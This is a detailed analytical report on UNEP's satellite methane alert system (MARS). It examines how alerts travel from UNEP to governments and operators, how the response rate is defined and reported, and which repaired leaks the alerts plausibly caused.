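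The larger difference concerns the reply. Under the IEA procedure, the operator must send the government a completed form by a set date, even if it found nothing or has not yet fixed the leak. OGCI's summary of its six steps contains no deadlines, and the company answers whoever sent the alert "following company protocols", which could allow a quick and full answer or none at all. After a repair, however, OGCI asks the company to return to the source, confirm that the emissions have stopped, and resume the repair if they haven't.

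### What UNEP publishes

UNEP publishes its detections on the Eye on Methane website after 30 days, including plumes it sent no alert about. For each notified plume, the public can see whether the government or operator gave feedback. An earlier version of the policy allowed 45 to 75 days, and the site then showed only whether UNEP had notified the government, so the public could not see which alerts had gone unanswered.

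UNEP's *Eye on Methane* page for MARS now offers a file of response rates by country, and in 2026 UNEP began publishing a monthly list of the 50 largest methane sources detected by satellite. A source that ranked 49th in April had dropped off the list by June after a successful repair, according to UNEP's *Eye on Methane Data Platform*. Governments can also review new and past alerts in a private area of the site, so an official who never saw the original email can still find the case.

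Publication can come before the official's report to IMEO is due. The IEA counts the 30 days to publication from the alert, which in the example gives 3 April, the day the report is due. UNEP counts them from the detection in its FAQ, which gives 31 March. On that count, the site could show no feedback even though everyone had met their deadlines. The gap is much longer for less urgent cases, where the report would be due on 3 May or 2 June. A government can avoid this by sending IMEO the operator's first findings as soon as they arrive.

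### Where an alert can stop

Where national law adds no duty to respond, an alert can stop at any of these handovers without anyone breaking a rule:

| Handover | How the alert can stop |
|---|---|
| UNEP to government | The Permanent Representative doesn't forward it, or the country has neither a representative nor a focal point |
| Government to operator | The focal point can't identify the operator, or doesn't contact it |
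| Part-owner to operator | An OGMP 2.0 member with a share in the site receives the alert but doesn't raise it with the company that runs the site |
| Company office to field staff | The alert reaches an employee who doesn't deal with methane and doesn't pass it on |
| One company to another | A company replies that the site isn't its own, and nobody contacts the real operator |
| Operator to government | The operator doesn't return the form, whether or not it has fixed the leak |
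| Government to UNEP | The official files the operator's answer without sending it to IMEO |

The operator in the example may not know that its flare is out if the alert stops at the first handover. If the alert stops at the last, the flare may have been burning again for weeks. Later satellite images might show that the methane has gone, but without a reply UNEP can't tell whether the alert contributed.

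## What the response rate counts and what it shows

MARS's response rate counts only information that makes it all the way back to UNEP. An alert that stops at the last handover therefore lowers the rate as much as one that nobody opened. UNEP has given three figures:

| Date | Response rate | Alerts sent | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1 per cent | 1,200 | 15 |
| October 2025 | More than 12 per cent | Over 3,500 | About 120 sources (calculated below) |
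| June 2026 | 13 per cent | Over 5,000 | No figure from UNEP |

The 2024 counts, 15 responses to 1,200 notifications, come from UNEP's press release *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024). The response rate was 1.25 per cent, which UNEP rounded to 1 per cent.

The number of responses for 2025 has to be estimated from UNEP's statement that the 88 per cent of sources without a response amounted to "over 900 individual sources". If 900 is 88 per cent, IMEO had sent alerts about roughly 1,020 sources and received responses for about 120. "Over 900" could mean as many as 999, which would give about 1,135 sources and 136 with a response.

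For 2026, UNEP gave the response rate and the total number of alerts but not the number of responses. The October 2025 rate was "more than" 12 per cent, so the rise to 13 per cent could be well under one percentage point. EcoPortal's account of UNEP's announcement at COP31 in November includes a new count of mitigated sources but no new response rate, so 13 per cent is the latest available figure.

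### What counts as a response

UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2024* (2024) defines a response as "plume-level information provided to UNEP". In 2025 UNEP asked for "detailed information on the emission event that triggered the alert", along with any action taken to reduce the emissions. By June 2026 a response meant that someone investigates the alert and sends information back, but UNEP did not say whether IMEO had started to check that an investigation took place.

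None of these definitions requires a repair, so the replies about the unrepaired flare in the Gulf of Thailand count as responses. An operator can also respond by explaining that the release was planned and legal.

The information doesn't have to be correct either. According to UNEP, inspectors in Neuquén found venting that contradicted the operator's first reports. Without an inspection, a wrong explanation could be counted as a response.

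The response rate can miss repairs that nobody reports to IMEO. IMEO had been detecting a persistent methane source in Iraq's Mesopotamian Foredeep Basin since late 2023, but by September 2024 satellites no longer detected it. When IMEO contacted the focal point and the operator, it learned that the operator had dug up a leaking gas pipeline and repaired it. Without that exchange, the source would still have been counted as unanswered even though the leak had stopped.

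A reply that only confirms receipt doesn't seem to count as a response, because it contains no detailed information about the emissions. Nobody outside UNEP can therefore tell from the response rate how many alerts someone read or forwarded, though the share is presumably higher than 13 per cent.

### How "unanswered" became "unfixed"

UN News, the UN's own news service, described the 2024 figure accurately. Its story, which appeared as Global Issues' *COP29* (2024), said 1 per cent of notifications had been "answered". But UNEP's executive director was already treating answering an alert and fixing the leak as one step. UNEP quoted her urging governments and companies to start "responding to alerts by plugging leaks".

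In its 2025 report, UNEP described what was supposed to be the same figure in three ways. The wording in the MARS chapter, that almost 90 per cent of alerts "go unanswered", is the only one that fits UNEP's definition. In the executive summary the alerts "lack follow-up", and in the foreword the emission events "go unaddressed by governments and companies".

The press used stronger words. According to Withers's Reuters story *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly* (2025), recipients were not even acknowledging almost 90 per cent of the leaks, and in 2024 only 1 per cent of alerts had "resulted in action to prevent them". UN News (2025) likewise described the rise from 1 to 12 per cent as a rise in alerts "leading to action", and Global Issues called most alerts "ignored" in its headline for the story.

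Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* also uses "ignored" in its headline, and reports that nearly 90 per cent of "detected leaks" go unaddressed. This also changes the denominator from alerts to detected leaks, many of which IMEO sends no alert about. By July 2026, the headline of a UN News story on Global Issues said that most leaks "go unfixed".

These words make different claims:

| Word | Claim | Can the response rate support it? |
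|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | UNEP has received no detailed information | Yes |
| Unacknowledged | Nobody has confirmed receipt | No, because a bare confirmation isn't a response |
| Ignored | Nobody has looked into the alert | No, because a company can investigate without replying |
| Unaddressed | Nobody has done anything about the emissions | No, because a company can repair a leak without replying |
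| Unfixed | The leak continues | No, because it may have stopped, and a leak with a response may continue |

"Unfixed" is the furthest from what UNEP measures, and it can make the results look worse or better than they are. Some of the unanswered alerts concern short releases that ended on their own before the email arrived, leaving nothing to fix. But a reader told that 87 per cent of leaks go unfixed will naturally assume that companies fixed the other 13 per cent, when far fewer repairs have been confirmed.

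UNEP's description of its successes has changed in a similar way. In its 2025 report, UNEP listed 19 new cases among the emission reductions that MARS had "facilitated or verified". In its annual report for the same year, UNEP wrote that alerts "led to the repair of at least 19 leaks". But verifying a reduction only means confirming that it happened, and the operator might have made the repair without an alert.

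### Testing the twelvefold rise

In a 2025 report, UNEP said that responses had risen twelvefold in a year, but elsewhere in the report it put the increase at "more than tenfold". The twelvefold figure evidently comes from dividing the new response rate of 12 per cent by the earlier rate, rounded to 1 per cent. The exact earlier rate was 1.25 per cent, so the increase was 9.6-fold, or tenfold if "more than 12 per cent" meant 12.5 per cent.

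The change in what the rate counts is a bigger problem than rounding. The 2024 rate was a share of notified plumes. During 2025 IMEO switched to sending alerts about sources, and UNEP's figure of 88 per cent without a response is a share of sources. Counting plumes and counting sources can produce very different rates from the same events.

Suppose satellites detect ten leaking sources. Nine of them produce one plume each, while the tenth leaks for months and produces 11, so there are 20 plumes in all. IMEO notifies someone about every plume. The response rate then depends on who replies and on what IMEO counts:

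| Who replies | Rate by plume | Rate by source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tenth operator, about all 11 plumes | 11 of 20 (55 per cent) | 1 of 10 (10 per cent) |
| Only the tenth operator, about one plume | 1 of 20 (5 per cent) | 1 of 10 (10 per cent) |
| Three of the other operators | 3 of 20 (15 per cent) | 3 of 10 (30 per cent) |

Counting sources instead of plumes would lower the rate in the first case and double it in the other two, even if nobody behaved differently. It would also stop a single chronic leak from dominating the result. But if one reply is enough for a source to count as answered, later plumes from that source could go unanswered without lowering the rate. UNEP does not specify in its published definition whether one reply is enough.

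UNEP did not recalculate the 2024 rate by source in its 2025 chapter on MARS, but a rough estimate is possible. By early 2026 IMEO had notified about 3.7 plumes for each source. If the ratio was the same in 2024, the 1,200 notifications concerned about 320 sources. The 15 responses can have covered at most 15 of these, or 4.7 per cent. At that rate, 12 per cent would be only about two and a half times the 2024 figure.

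The responses could also have covered fewer sources, with four a plausible minimum because by November 2024 UNEP knew of action on leaks in Algeria, Azerbaijan, Nigeria and the United States. If they covered four of the 320 sources, the response rate would be 1.25 per cent, the same as the rate by plume, and the rise would again be nearly tenfold. Counted consistently by source, the response rate therefore probably rose between two and a half and ten times. These limits are rough because there may have been fewer plumes per source in 2024, when IMEO had watched most sites for less time.

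UNEP adds to the uncertainty by applying the 12 per cent to "alerts" in some passages and to sources in another. Reuters applied it to all 3,500 alerts, which would mean 420 responses. The percentage can be right for both alerts and sources only if the sources with a response produced about as many plumes each as the sources without one. That is possible, but UNEP has published nothing that shows it.

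The figures don't support the precise claim of a twelvefold rise, but they do show an improvement. The number of sources with a response grew from at most 15 to about 120, while the number of sources IMEO sent alerts about grew perhaps threefold.

### From detected plumes to mitigated sources

The response rate describes one step of a longer process. Two sets of figures, a few months apart, cover most of the others. One is from UNEP's report of October 2025. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, who work on MARS, gave the other in early 2026:

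| Stage | October 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plumes detected in all sectors | 14,638 | Over 20,000 |
| Oil and gas plumes detected | 10,847 | No figure |
| Oil and gas plumes notified | 4,058 | Over 5,600 |
| Sources notified | About 1,020 (calculated) | Over 1,500 |
| Sources with a response | About 120 (calculated) | Over 170 |
| Sources mitigated | 25 | Nearly 25 |

The table switches between counting plumes and counting sources halfway down, so dividing the 170 sources with a response by the 5,600 notified plumes would give a meaningless 3 per cent. The number of notified plumes in October 2025 is also higher than the "over 3,500 alerts" in the same report. UNEP doesn't explain the difference, though one message can cover several plumes.

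Much of the reduction happens before any government or company is involved. By October 2025 IMEO had sent no alert about 63 per cent of the oil and gas plumes it had detected. Most of these plumes were old. IMEO aims to notify recipients within 15 days of the satellite observation, and a plume that an analyst finds in an archived image is long past that limit. IMEO sent alerts about 2,203 of the 3,022 plumes new to the platform in 2025, or 73 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of plumes from before 2025.

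The figures can be compared directly from the fourth row on. In early 2026 IMEO had feedback on about 11 per cent of the notified sources, which is close to the published response rates and suggests that those rates count sources. About 15 per cent of the sources with feedback had been mitigated, which is less than 2 per cent of all notified sources. The number of mitigated sources has since reached 46, which is 3 per cent of all notified sources if IMEO has sent no alerts about new sources in the meantime, and less if it has.

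The small number of mitigated sources leaves out some leaks that operators have acted on. According to Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues, the feedback so far links most detected plumes to short, permitted operational events, including planned work and emergency releases. In other cases, the operator has made a temporary fix or needs months or years for a permanent one, and IMEO doesn't yet count the source as mitigated.

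This explanation deserves some caution because it rests on replies about roughly one source in nine. An operator that has neglected a pipeline for years has more reason to keep quiet than one with a permit for its release, so permitted releases may be much more common among answered alerts than unanswered ones.

The two columns also suggest a trend. If both columns cover the whole period since MARS began, the number of notified sources rose by about 480 from one to the other, while the number with a response rose by only about 50, roughly one in ten. Newer sources were then no more likely to have a response than older ones. Delay may be part of the reason, since some of the latest alerts had gone out only weeks earlier. As long as IMEO keeps sending alerts about new sources, some will always be too recent to have been answered.

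### Differences between countries

Hardly any country has a response rate close to the global rate of 13 per cent. By June 2026, ten of the 33 countries that had received alerts had reached a response rate of 80 per cent. Argentina, Yemen and Oman have each answered nearly all their alerts, according to UNEP. Yemen's focal point investigates every detection even though the country lacks methane detection equipment.

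Ten countries have high response rates, but the world rate is only 13 per cent because those countries have at most about 16 per cent of all notified sources. If they had 20 per cent, their responses alone would bring the world rate to at least 16 per cent. The remaining 23 countries have at least about 84 per cent of the sources and leave most of their alerts unanswered. Even if the ten leading countries answered every alert, the world rate would rise by only about three points.

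The average response rate was nearly a third for countries with a focal point and 2 per cent for countries without one. These averages probably give each country the same weight, however many leaks it has. If they were shares of all the sources in each group, about two thirds of the world's notified sources would have to be in the 14 countries without a focal point. That is hard to believe, because Turkmenistan alone, which has a focal point, accounted for about half of the notified plumes in the largest published sample.

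The United States is the most disputed case. Earthworks, an American environmental campaign group, puts the country's response rate at 2 per cent, citing a 2025 UNEP report. The MARS chapter of UNEP's report for that year does not contain this figure, so the claim remains unconfirmed. The figure may come from other UNEP data, such as the file of national response rates on the Eye on Methane website. Earthworks may also have confused it with the 2 per cent average for countries without a focal point, though the United States had one in October 2025.

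The true US response rate matters because satellites detect so many emission events in the country. Earthworks quotes an IEA count of 1,300 very large oil and gas emission events there since 2022, about a tenth of the world total. A low US rate would therefore lower the world rate far more than Yemen's perfect rate can raise it.

### The target of 80 per cent by 2030

In June 2026 UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charitable organisation of the American businessman Michael Bloomberg, announced a plan to help countries raise their response rate to 80 per cent by 2030. Bloomberg Philanthropies will support the expansion of IMEO and MARS, but the announcement did not include a sum. The plan includes training officials to interpret and respond to alerts. UNEP also intends to give national oil companies more help through OGMP 2.0 and to make its data easier to use.

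It is unclear from the announcement whether the 80 per cent target applies to each country or only to the world as a whole. If it applies to the world, a few countries will decide the outcome. Suppose Turkmenistan has about half of all notified sources, as it did of plumes in the sample above. Even if every other country answered every alert, Turkmenistan would have to answer about 60 per cent of its own for the world rate to reach 80 per cent. Its share of sources may be smaller than its share of plumes, because clear desert skies let satellites see the same leak repeatedly. UNEP counts Turkmenistan among the countries that are increasingly responding to alerts.

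The response rate would have to rise by about 15 percentage points a year to get from 13 to 80 per cent by the end of 2030, but it rose by one point at most between October 2025 and June 2026.

Reaching the 80 per cent target would mean responses on about 1,200 of the 1,500 sources in the early 2026 total, instead of 170. IMEO would then know what caused most large leaks and, often, how long they lasted. It could also test whether short, permitted releases account for most plumes, because the answers would no longer come only from the most willing countries.

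UNEP aims for the causes of leaks to be investigated and "put on a path to mitigation", so it could meet its 80 per cent target without operators having repaired 80 per cent of the leaks. UN News, however, reported on Global Issues that the plan is to "investigate and fix 80 per cent of major leaks" and that ten countries already do this. Those countries have a response rate of 80 per cent, but UNEP has not claimed that they fixed 80 per cent of their leaks.

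Present figures show how far the response rate could exceed the share of sources mitigated. If 15 per cent of the sources with a response were mitigated, as in early 2026, 1,200 responses would mean about 180 mitigated sources, or 12 per cent of the 1,500. The proportion mitigated may rise as operators finish long repairs. It may also fall, because a form stating that a company had permission to vent counts as much as one reporting a new valve, so a government can meet the target most easily by collecting explanations.

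Alerts about coal mines and landfills could instead lower the rate. UNEP hasn't made clear whether its 13 per cent includes any of them. Suppose IMEO has responses about 195 of 1,500 oil and gas sources, which is 13 per cent, and then sends alerts about 500 coal and waste sources to officials who have never dealt with MARS. If none of those officials reply at first, the rate falls below 10 per cent, even though oil and gas operators respond as often as before. Separate rates for each sector would prevent readers from mistaking the expansion for a decline in responses.

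## What happened when alerts were answered

The 46 sources that UNEP counts as mitigated range from an Algerian facility that had leaked for decades to a Libyan flare that went out for about four hours. The alert clearly mattered in some cases, but in others the emissions would probably have ended without it.

### The Algerian leak

One of the oldest persistent methane sources on record was in Algeria's Hassi Messaoud oilfield. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues call it a gas disposal facility, while UNEP's *Satellite data to methane action*, a November 2024 case study, calls it an oil well. Every high-quality satellite image since 2013 showed a plume there, and signs of one date back to 1999. That is probably why some accounts say the source leaked for at least a decade and others say 25 years.

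Researchers found the persistent releases at Hassi Messaoud before UNEP did, using satellite images from 2021. The releases amounted to tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The leak continued for another three years after the researchers published their findings.

IMEO began sending alerts about the facility in June 2024. It also worked with the Algerian authorities, who named focal points. IMEO staff presented the case again at a training course it held in Algeria. The focal points promised to investigate. On 14 October, about four months after the first alert, the emissions stopped. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues give the date but don't explain what the operator changed at the site.

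An October 2024 image of the site was the first without a plume. The national and company focal points returned detailed feedback forms, and operators spoke publicly about the case at COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku that November. According to Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, the forms and statements confirmed that the operator had acted because of the alerts.

IMEO calculated the annual figure of 27,500 tonnes by averaging the emission rates in its 2024 images, about 3.1 tonnes an hour, and multiplying by the 8,760 hours in a year. This assumes that the source leaked day and night. The unbroken run of plumes supports the assumption, although most satellites pass over at about the same time of day. The calculation uses no earlier images, so it doesn't establish how much methane escaped before 2024. If the rate had been constant, a decade of leaking would have released 275,000 tonnes.

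The leak, though large, accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the sector's methane emissions in Algeria. The consultancy Carbon Limits puts that total at about 2.3 million tonnes a year, according to IntelliNews' *Algeria, Nigeria offer biggest opportunities in Africa for low-cost methane emissions cuts*. Carbon Limits estimates that keeping the country's flares lit would cut emissions by around 238,000 tonnes a year, nearly nine times the amount from the leak.

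### Repairs in other countries

A leaking valve in Kazakhstan went unrepaired for nearly two years after the leak was detected, though the repair itself took far less time. EMIT detected the source in June 2023, and MARS found nine more plumes in July and August 2024, averaging 2.3 tonnes an hour. IMEO then alerted the government and the company, and the operator replaced the valve on 7 April 2025. UNEP describes what seems to be the same repair, which the crew did without specialised equipment. They looked, listened and smelled for the leak, and applied soap foam, which bubbles where gas escapes.

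UNEP writes that the crew found the valve "swiftly", but more than seven months had passed since the last of the nine plumes. If the valve leaked at the average rate during those months, it released about 12,600 tonnes. In Nigeria, a company fixed a six-month leak in less than two weeks just by replacing faulty equipment, according to Africa Science News' *UNEP says Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth*.

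In Turkmenistan's Abadanchylyk field, worn pipelines between gas wells and their collection points were leaking. IMEO sent alerts about one of them in October 2024 and again in May and June 2025. The state company Turkmengaz repaired it only after the last alert. On 22 June, satellites detected two more leaks in the field, and IMEO had also sent an alert about one of these in October 2024. Turkmengaz repaired both within two days. That was unusually fast, since an alert can take longer than that to go out. A crew may already have been working in the field.

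Satellites detected a leak from a gas pipeline at Al-Akkas in Iraq on 17 April 2025. The operator dug up and repaired the pipe about six weeks later, at the end of May, and blamed the delay on logistical and operational difficulties.

UNEP lists four cases in the Meseta Espinosa field in Santa Cruz, Argentina. In three of them, a flare failed because the gas contained too much carbon dioxide to burn. The operator modified the burners and changed the supply to the pilot, the small flame that keeps a flare alight. UNEP's report says the pilot now receives "fresh water", probably a mistranslation of the Spanish *gas dulce*, gas with few impurities. In the fourth case, low temperatures disrupted a separator, a vessel that splits gas from liquids, and gas flowed into a storage tank. Satellites detected the plume on 7 June 2025, and the operator fixed the equipment on 9 June.

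Two Libyan cases needed no new parts. The flare that strong winds blew out in June 2025 was burning gas for safety during low production, and the operator had to get safety clearance before relighting it. At another site, methane was escaping from tanks of drilling mud, a mixture of diesel and other materials that lubricates and cools a drill. IMEO found the site when it ran its AI model on more than 300 Libyan oil and gas facilities. The company stopped the emissions by using up the mud.

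Some answered alerts have led only to temporary fixes. The flame on a damaged flare stack in Iraq keeps going out, and the operator relights it after each alert while working to replace the damaged equipment. In the Gulf of Mexico, an early attempt to stop a persistent leak failed. As of 2025, the Mexican state oil company, Pemex, was studying whether it could upgrade the infrastructure.

### The running total

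UNEP has reported the methane from these cases in different ways:

| Date | Sources mitigated | Countries | Methane reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 6 (calculated) | 4 (calculated) | Algeria: 27,500 tonnes a year |
| October 2025 | 25 | 10 | 19 new cases: 52 tonnes an hour |
| May 2026 | 41 | 11 | All 41: 1.2 million tonnes since early 2023 |
| November 2026 | 46 | 13 | Five new cases: 125,000 tonnes |

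The May figures come from The Chemical Engineer, and the November figures from Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions equivalent to taking 26 million cars off* (2026). The five newest cases are in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico.

The 41 sources emitted the 1.2 million tonnes before they stopped, so it isn't a saving. UNEP's comparison with cars obscures this. At COP31 it said that action on methane had the same effect as taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. It equated the 125,000 tonnes from the five new sources with nearly 2.5 million cars, and at that ratio 26 million cars correspond to 1.3 million tonnes. This is almost exactly the sum of 1.2 million and 125,000, so UNEP evidently counted methane that had already been emitted.

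The methane saved is the amount the sources would have emitted without the alerts, which depends on how long they would have continued. If the Algerian source would otherwise have kept leaking until November 2026, its repair had saved about 57,000 tonnes by then. The alert about the Libyan flare may have saved nothing, because the operator might have relit the flare just as quickly without MARS.

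The 1.3 million tonnes equals 1.6 per cent of the IEA's estimate of annual methane emissions from oil and gas operations. Because the sources released it over more than three years, their share of emissions in that period was about half of one per cent. Operators in Turkmenistan have fixed eight sources. In The Chemical Engineer's *Canada plugs ‘major source’ of methane emissions from oil and gas field*, MARS's programme manager, Meghan Demeter, calls this "an incredible first step" but "not yet a breakthrough in the overall magnitude of emissions".

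UNEP may also have changed what it counts. The total rose by 16 between October 2025 and May 2026, but only six of the sources stopped emitting in 2026. The other ten must have stopped earlier, so UNEP either confirmed them late or began to include cases it had previously left out.

In March 2026, Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues still reported nearly 25 mitigated sources. Their plume counts were well above those of October, so this was probably not just an old figure. They may have applied a stricter rule or counted sites instead of separate events. Counting by site can give a much lower total. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues, for example, treat Meseta Espinosa as one mitigation case, while UNEP counts four there. Press accounts of the newer totals mention no change of rule, so the reason for the discrepancy remains unclear.

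The count doesn't show repairs speeding up. UNEP added 19 cases in the 11 months to October 2025, then 16 in seven months, and five in the five months to November 2026. Some recent repairs may not have been confirmed yet.

### What a satellite can confirm

The number of plume-free images that IMEO needs to confirm a repair depends on how regularly the source used to appear. The Algerian leak was so strong that analysts had at least a 90 per cent chance of seeing it in a clear image. If it had continued at the same rate, they would have missed it in two clear images in a row about once in a hundred times, assuming that the misses were independent. They could still have overlooked a much smaller remaining leak.

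Intermittent sources are harder. At one of the Turkmen pipelines, IMEO detected seven emission events in about 11 months. Sentinel-2 and Landsat together pass over every two days, so a plume appeared on roughly 4 per cent of passes. If the leak continued unchanged, the chance of seeing no plume in *n* images would be:

0.96ⁿ

This falls below 5 per cent only after about 73 images, or nearly five months of clear skies. UNEP listed the pipeline as a verified repair in October 2025, about four months after the final alert, so it probably relied partly on what Turkmengaz told it.

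A temporary production halt can also look like a repair. At the Kamil Field in Yemen, plumes returned after such halts, and the operator eventually shut the well permanently.

Satellite images show even less about why emissions stopped. The plume disappears whether a crew replaces a valve, a company closes the well or the field produces less gas. Flares are a partial exception because some satellites can detect the flame. In Neuquén, images have shown an active flare and no further plumes since the authorities followed up an alert. For most other repairs, UNEP has to ask the operator what changed.

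### Whether the leaks would have ended anyway

Operators have a reason to give MARS some credit for a repair, since a company would rather appear responsive than admit it had known about the leak for months. Outsiders can't check how many companies already knew, because IMEO keeps the feedback forms confidential.

In November 2024 UNEP still distinguished between two kinds of success. It said that it had "verified" action in Azerbaijan and the United States, whereas in Algeria and Nigeria its alerts and engagement had "led to direct action". Its 2025 total of "facilitated or verified" reductions combined the two, yet the same report described all 19 new cases as "mitigated thanks to IMEO". The individual cases don't support such a strong claim:

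| Case | How the emissions ended | Would they have ended without the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria, Hassi Messaoud | Operator acted after four months of alerts | Probably not soon |
| Kazakhstan, valve | Operator found and replaced it | Probably not until someone inspected the site |
| Turkmenistan, pipelines | Turkmengaz repaired them | Probably not soon; one had leaked on and off for 11 months |
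| Iraq, Al-Akkas pipeline | Operator repaired it after six weeks | Unclear, as lost gas gave the operator its own reason to act |
| Iraq, Mesopotamian Foredeep pipeline | Operator repaired it; IMEO learned why afterwards | Quite possibly |
| Argentina, flare burners | Operator modified them | Unclear; one fix came within weeks of detection |
| Argentina, separator | Operator repaired it within two days | Probably |
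| Libya, drilling mud | Company used the mud | Probably, but perhaps later |
| Libya, flare | Operator relit it after four hours | Almost certainly |
| Iraq, flare near Basra | Operator sent the gas to a newer facility | Probably |

UNEP was right to record that emissions from the Libyan flare had ended, but the MARS alert almost certainly arrived too late to have caused this. The operator relit the flare within hours, and IMEO normally takes at least a day to send an alert.

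The last case in the table, a flare, was the largest source that UNEP reported as mitigated in the first months of 2026. It had released the equivalent of 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide since 2023, or about 60,000 tonnes of methane. The flare appears to have been in the Zubair field, where the lead operator, the Italian company Eni, did not confirm that it had closed this source. The alerts may have influenced when the operator diverted the gas, but companies don't usually build gas facilities in response to alerts, and the investment in this one was probably already under way.

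Algeria offers the best evidence that MARS can help end leaks. Even if the leak had been certain to end by itself at some point between 2013 and mid-2024, a period of about 34 four-month spans, the chance of its ending in the four months after the first alert would have been only about 3 per cent. The operators' own statements make coincidence even less likely. But the alerts came with new focal points, a training course and personal contact with IMEO, so the case can't show what an email alone would have achieved. The published research from 2021 had provided much of the same information without ending the leak.

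IMEO could estimate the effect of answered alerts by checking how often similar sources stop when its alert reaches nobody, and subtracting that rate from the rate among answered alerts. The result would still need careful interpretation, because the governments that answer may also have better-run oil industries.

### When operators lose access to the data

One field study came closer to isolating the effect of information. *Access to Monitoring Data Reduces Methane Intensity at Operational Oil and Gas* describes continuous monitoring of 46 well sites and production facilities in two US basins. Operators in the first basin could see real-time methane data and receive leak alerts for the full ten months. Operators in the second had the same access for seven and a half months, after which the researchers withheld the data and alerts for about a month and a half while measurements continued.

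The researchers measured methane intensity, the amount of methane that escapes per unit of oil or gas a site handles. Emissions fell over time in both basins while operators had access. After the researchers cut off access in the second basin, the trend reversed and the implied methane intensity rose by more than 60 per cent. For example, an operator that had been losing 1 per cent of its gas would then have been losing more than 1.6 per cent.

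The result is plausible because leaks keep appearing and an operator without data takes longer to notice them. It would also mean that the benefit of information fades quickly once the data stops. MARS's repeated alerts about the failing flare in Iraq work similarly, since the operator learns from each one that the flare needs relighting.

But the study is weak evidence for an effect as large as 60 per cent, and the researchers claim only a correlation. They switched off access only once, in one basin, for about six weeks. Weather, maintenance or a few large leaks could have raised emissions in that time, and well sites already emitted a disproportionate share. Methane intensity also rises when production falls. If emissions stayed constant and output dropped by 37.5 per cent, intensity would rise by 60 per cent. The first basin kept its access throughout and offers some comparison, but its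 sites and operators may have differed. In a stronger test, the researchers would have randomly chosen which sites lost access and later restored it to see whether emissions fell again.

The operators in the study had agreed to monitoring and received the data directly, in real time. Any legal duties they had presumably stayed the same when their access to the data ended, so the result suggests that information alone can reduce emissions at companies prepared to use it. Most recipients of MARS alerts, by contrast, never asked for them. The alerts arrive days after the event, often through a government office, and recipients may have no crew to send and no interest in responding.

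## Why most alerts get no answer

Governments and companies that leave MARS alerts unanswered have said almost nothing in public about why. At COP29, Roland Kupers, the system's lead architect, said IMEO had expected the response rate "to be substantially higher", according to Sweetcrude Reports. Many of the recipients had signed the Global Methane Pledge. The reasons for not answering have to be inferred from the replies that did arrive, differences between countries, and guides written for recipients.

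Turkmenistan probably accounts for a large share of the unanswered alerts. It had about half of the notified plumes in the largest published sample. Worldwide, 13 of every 100 notified sources get a response. If Turkmenistan also has half of the notified sources, its response rate can't exceed 26 per cent, even if all 13 responses came from there, and at least 37 of the 87 unanswered sources would be in Turkmenistan. Its true share of sources may be smaller, but an explanation that doesn't fit Turkmenistan would still leave a large part of the unanswered alerts unexplained.

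### The recipient has no power over the operator

The government focal point who receives an alert may lack the power to make the oil company explain it, so the IEA advises governments to grant that power. The best evidence that this matters comes from Argentina, where the provinces own the oil and gas and UNEP puts the provincial focal points' response rate at 100 per cent.

Provinces can use their powers to limit gas releases, as Neuquén has done. *La regulación del metano vinculada a los combustibles fósiles en Argentina* (2025), a report by AAdeAA, a group of Argentine environmental lawyers, describes the provincial law. Oil producers need permission to release gas above a small allowance, and without it they pay a monthly charge of five times the average sale price of the gas. Producers must also report their releases and can be fined if they don't.

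The IEA describes a case in which an inspection after a MARS alert contradicted the operator's account. The authorities gave the company two days to submit a proper authorisation for venting, and ten days to stop venting unburned gas, upgrade the facility and install a remote ignition system for its burn pit. Satellite images confirmed the change within a few weeks of the alert. The company also sent feedback to IMEO after the authorities pressed it to.

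The other Argentine provinces make it harder to credit the law alone. AAdeAA point out that Santa Cruz's 2010 law on environmental clean-up doesn't mention venting, flaring or methane. Río Negro's 2024 law sets emission conditions for companies that want to extend their concessions. Yet UNEP credits the provincial focal points as a group with answering every alert. Owning the resource may give a province enough influence without a specific methane rule, or these provinces may have appointed officials who take the alerts seriously.

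Some operators fix leaks without being forced to. In March 2023, during the pilot phase, IMEO told the Argentine government about a facility where ruptured heat exchanger tubes were venting methane unnoticed. UNEP left recipients to decide how to respond. It says the government passed the details to the operator, which quickly removed the damaged equipment.

The main problem with this explanation is Turkmenistan, where the state owns Turkmengaz and the government can hardly lack power over it. The same is true of other countries where a national oil company runs the fields, although a focal point in an environment ministry may have little influence over a powerful state company.

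### The release is already over

Companies sometimes release gas on purpose and with permission, for example to empty a section of pipeline before working on it, or when they let a new well flow freely to clear it. OGCI puts the rates at roughly 100 to 1,000 kilograms an hour for a pipeline release or a well clean-up, and 1 to 10 tonnes an hour for emptying a large well. Satellites can detect many of these releases, but by the time an alert arrives a few days later, the work may have finished, leaving nothing to repair.

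Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues report that most plumes with feedback came from permitted, short events of this kind, including emergency releases. If the same is true of the unanswered alerts, most of them don't involve a company letting a leak continue.

But the finding covers only about one notified source in nine, and companies with a permit may be the readiest to reply. The following invented figures show how much this could distort the picture:

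| | Permitted, short releases | Neglected leaks | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources notified | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reply | 24 per cent | 5 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Replies | 120 | 50 | 170 |

Permitted releases account for 71 per cent of the replies but only a third of the sources. Operators might instead not bother to write about routine releases, in which case permitted releases would be even more common among the unanswered alerts.

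IMEO rates how persistently each source emits, whether or not anyone has replied to the alert, and these ratings could help explain why alerts go unanswered. If most of the unanswered sources were rated "sporadic", brief releases would be a likelier explanation. If many were "persistent", it would be hard to argue that the problem had ended by itself. However, the ratings can't show whether a release had a permit, and a site allowed to vent every day would also look persistent.

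Brief releases may also be a significant problem. Sentinel-2 and Landsat together pass over a site about every two days. If a release lasts three hours and could start at any time of day or night, the chance that a satellite passes over during it is roughly one in 16. The satellites would therefore miss about 15 such releases for each one they detect.

Operators can act on these releases even when there is nothing to repair. The IEA describes an OGMP 2.0 member in the Middle East that received an alert about emissions that occurred during maintenance. The company made a poster on how to avoid emissions during similar work and held information sessions for its staff.

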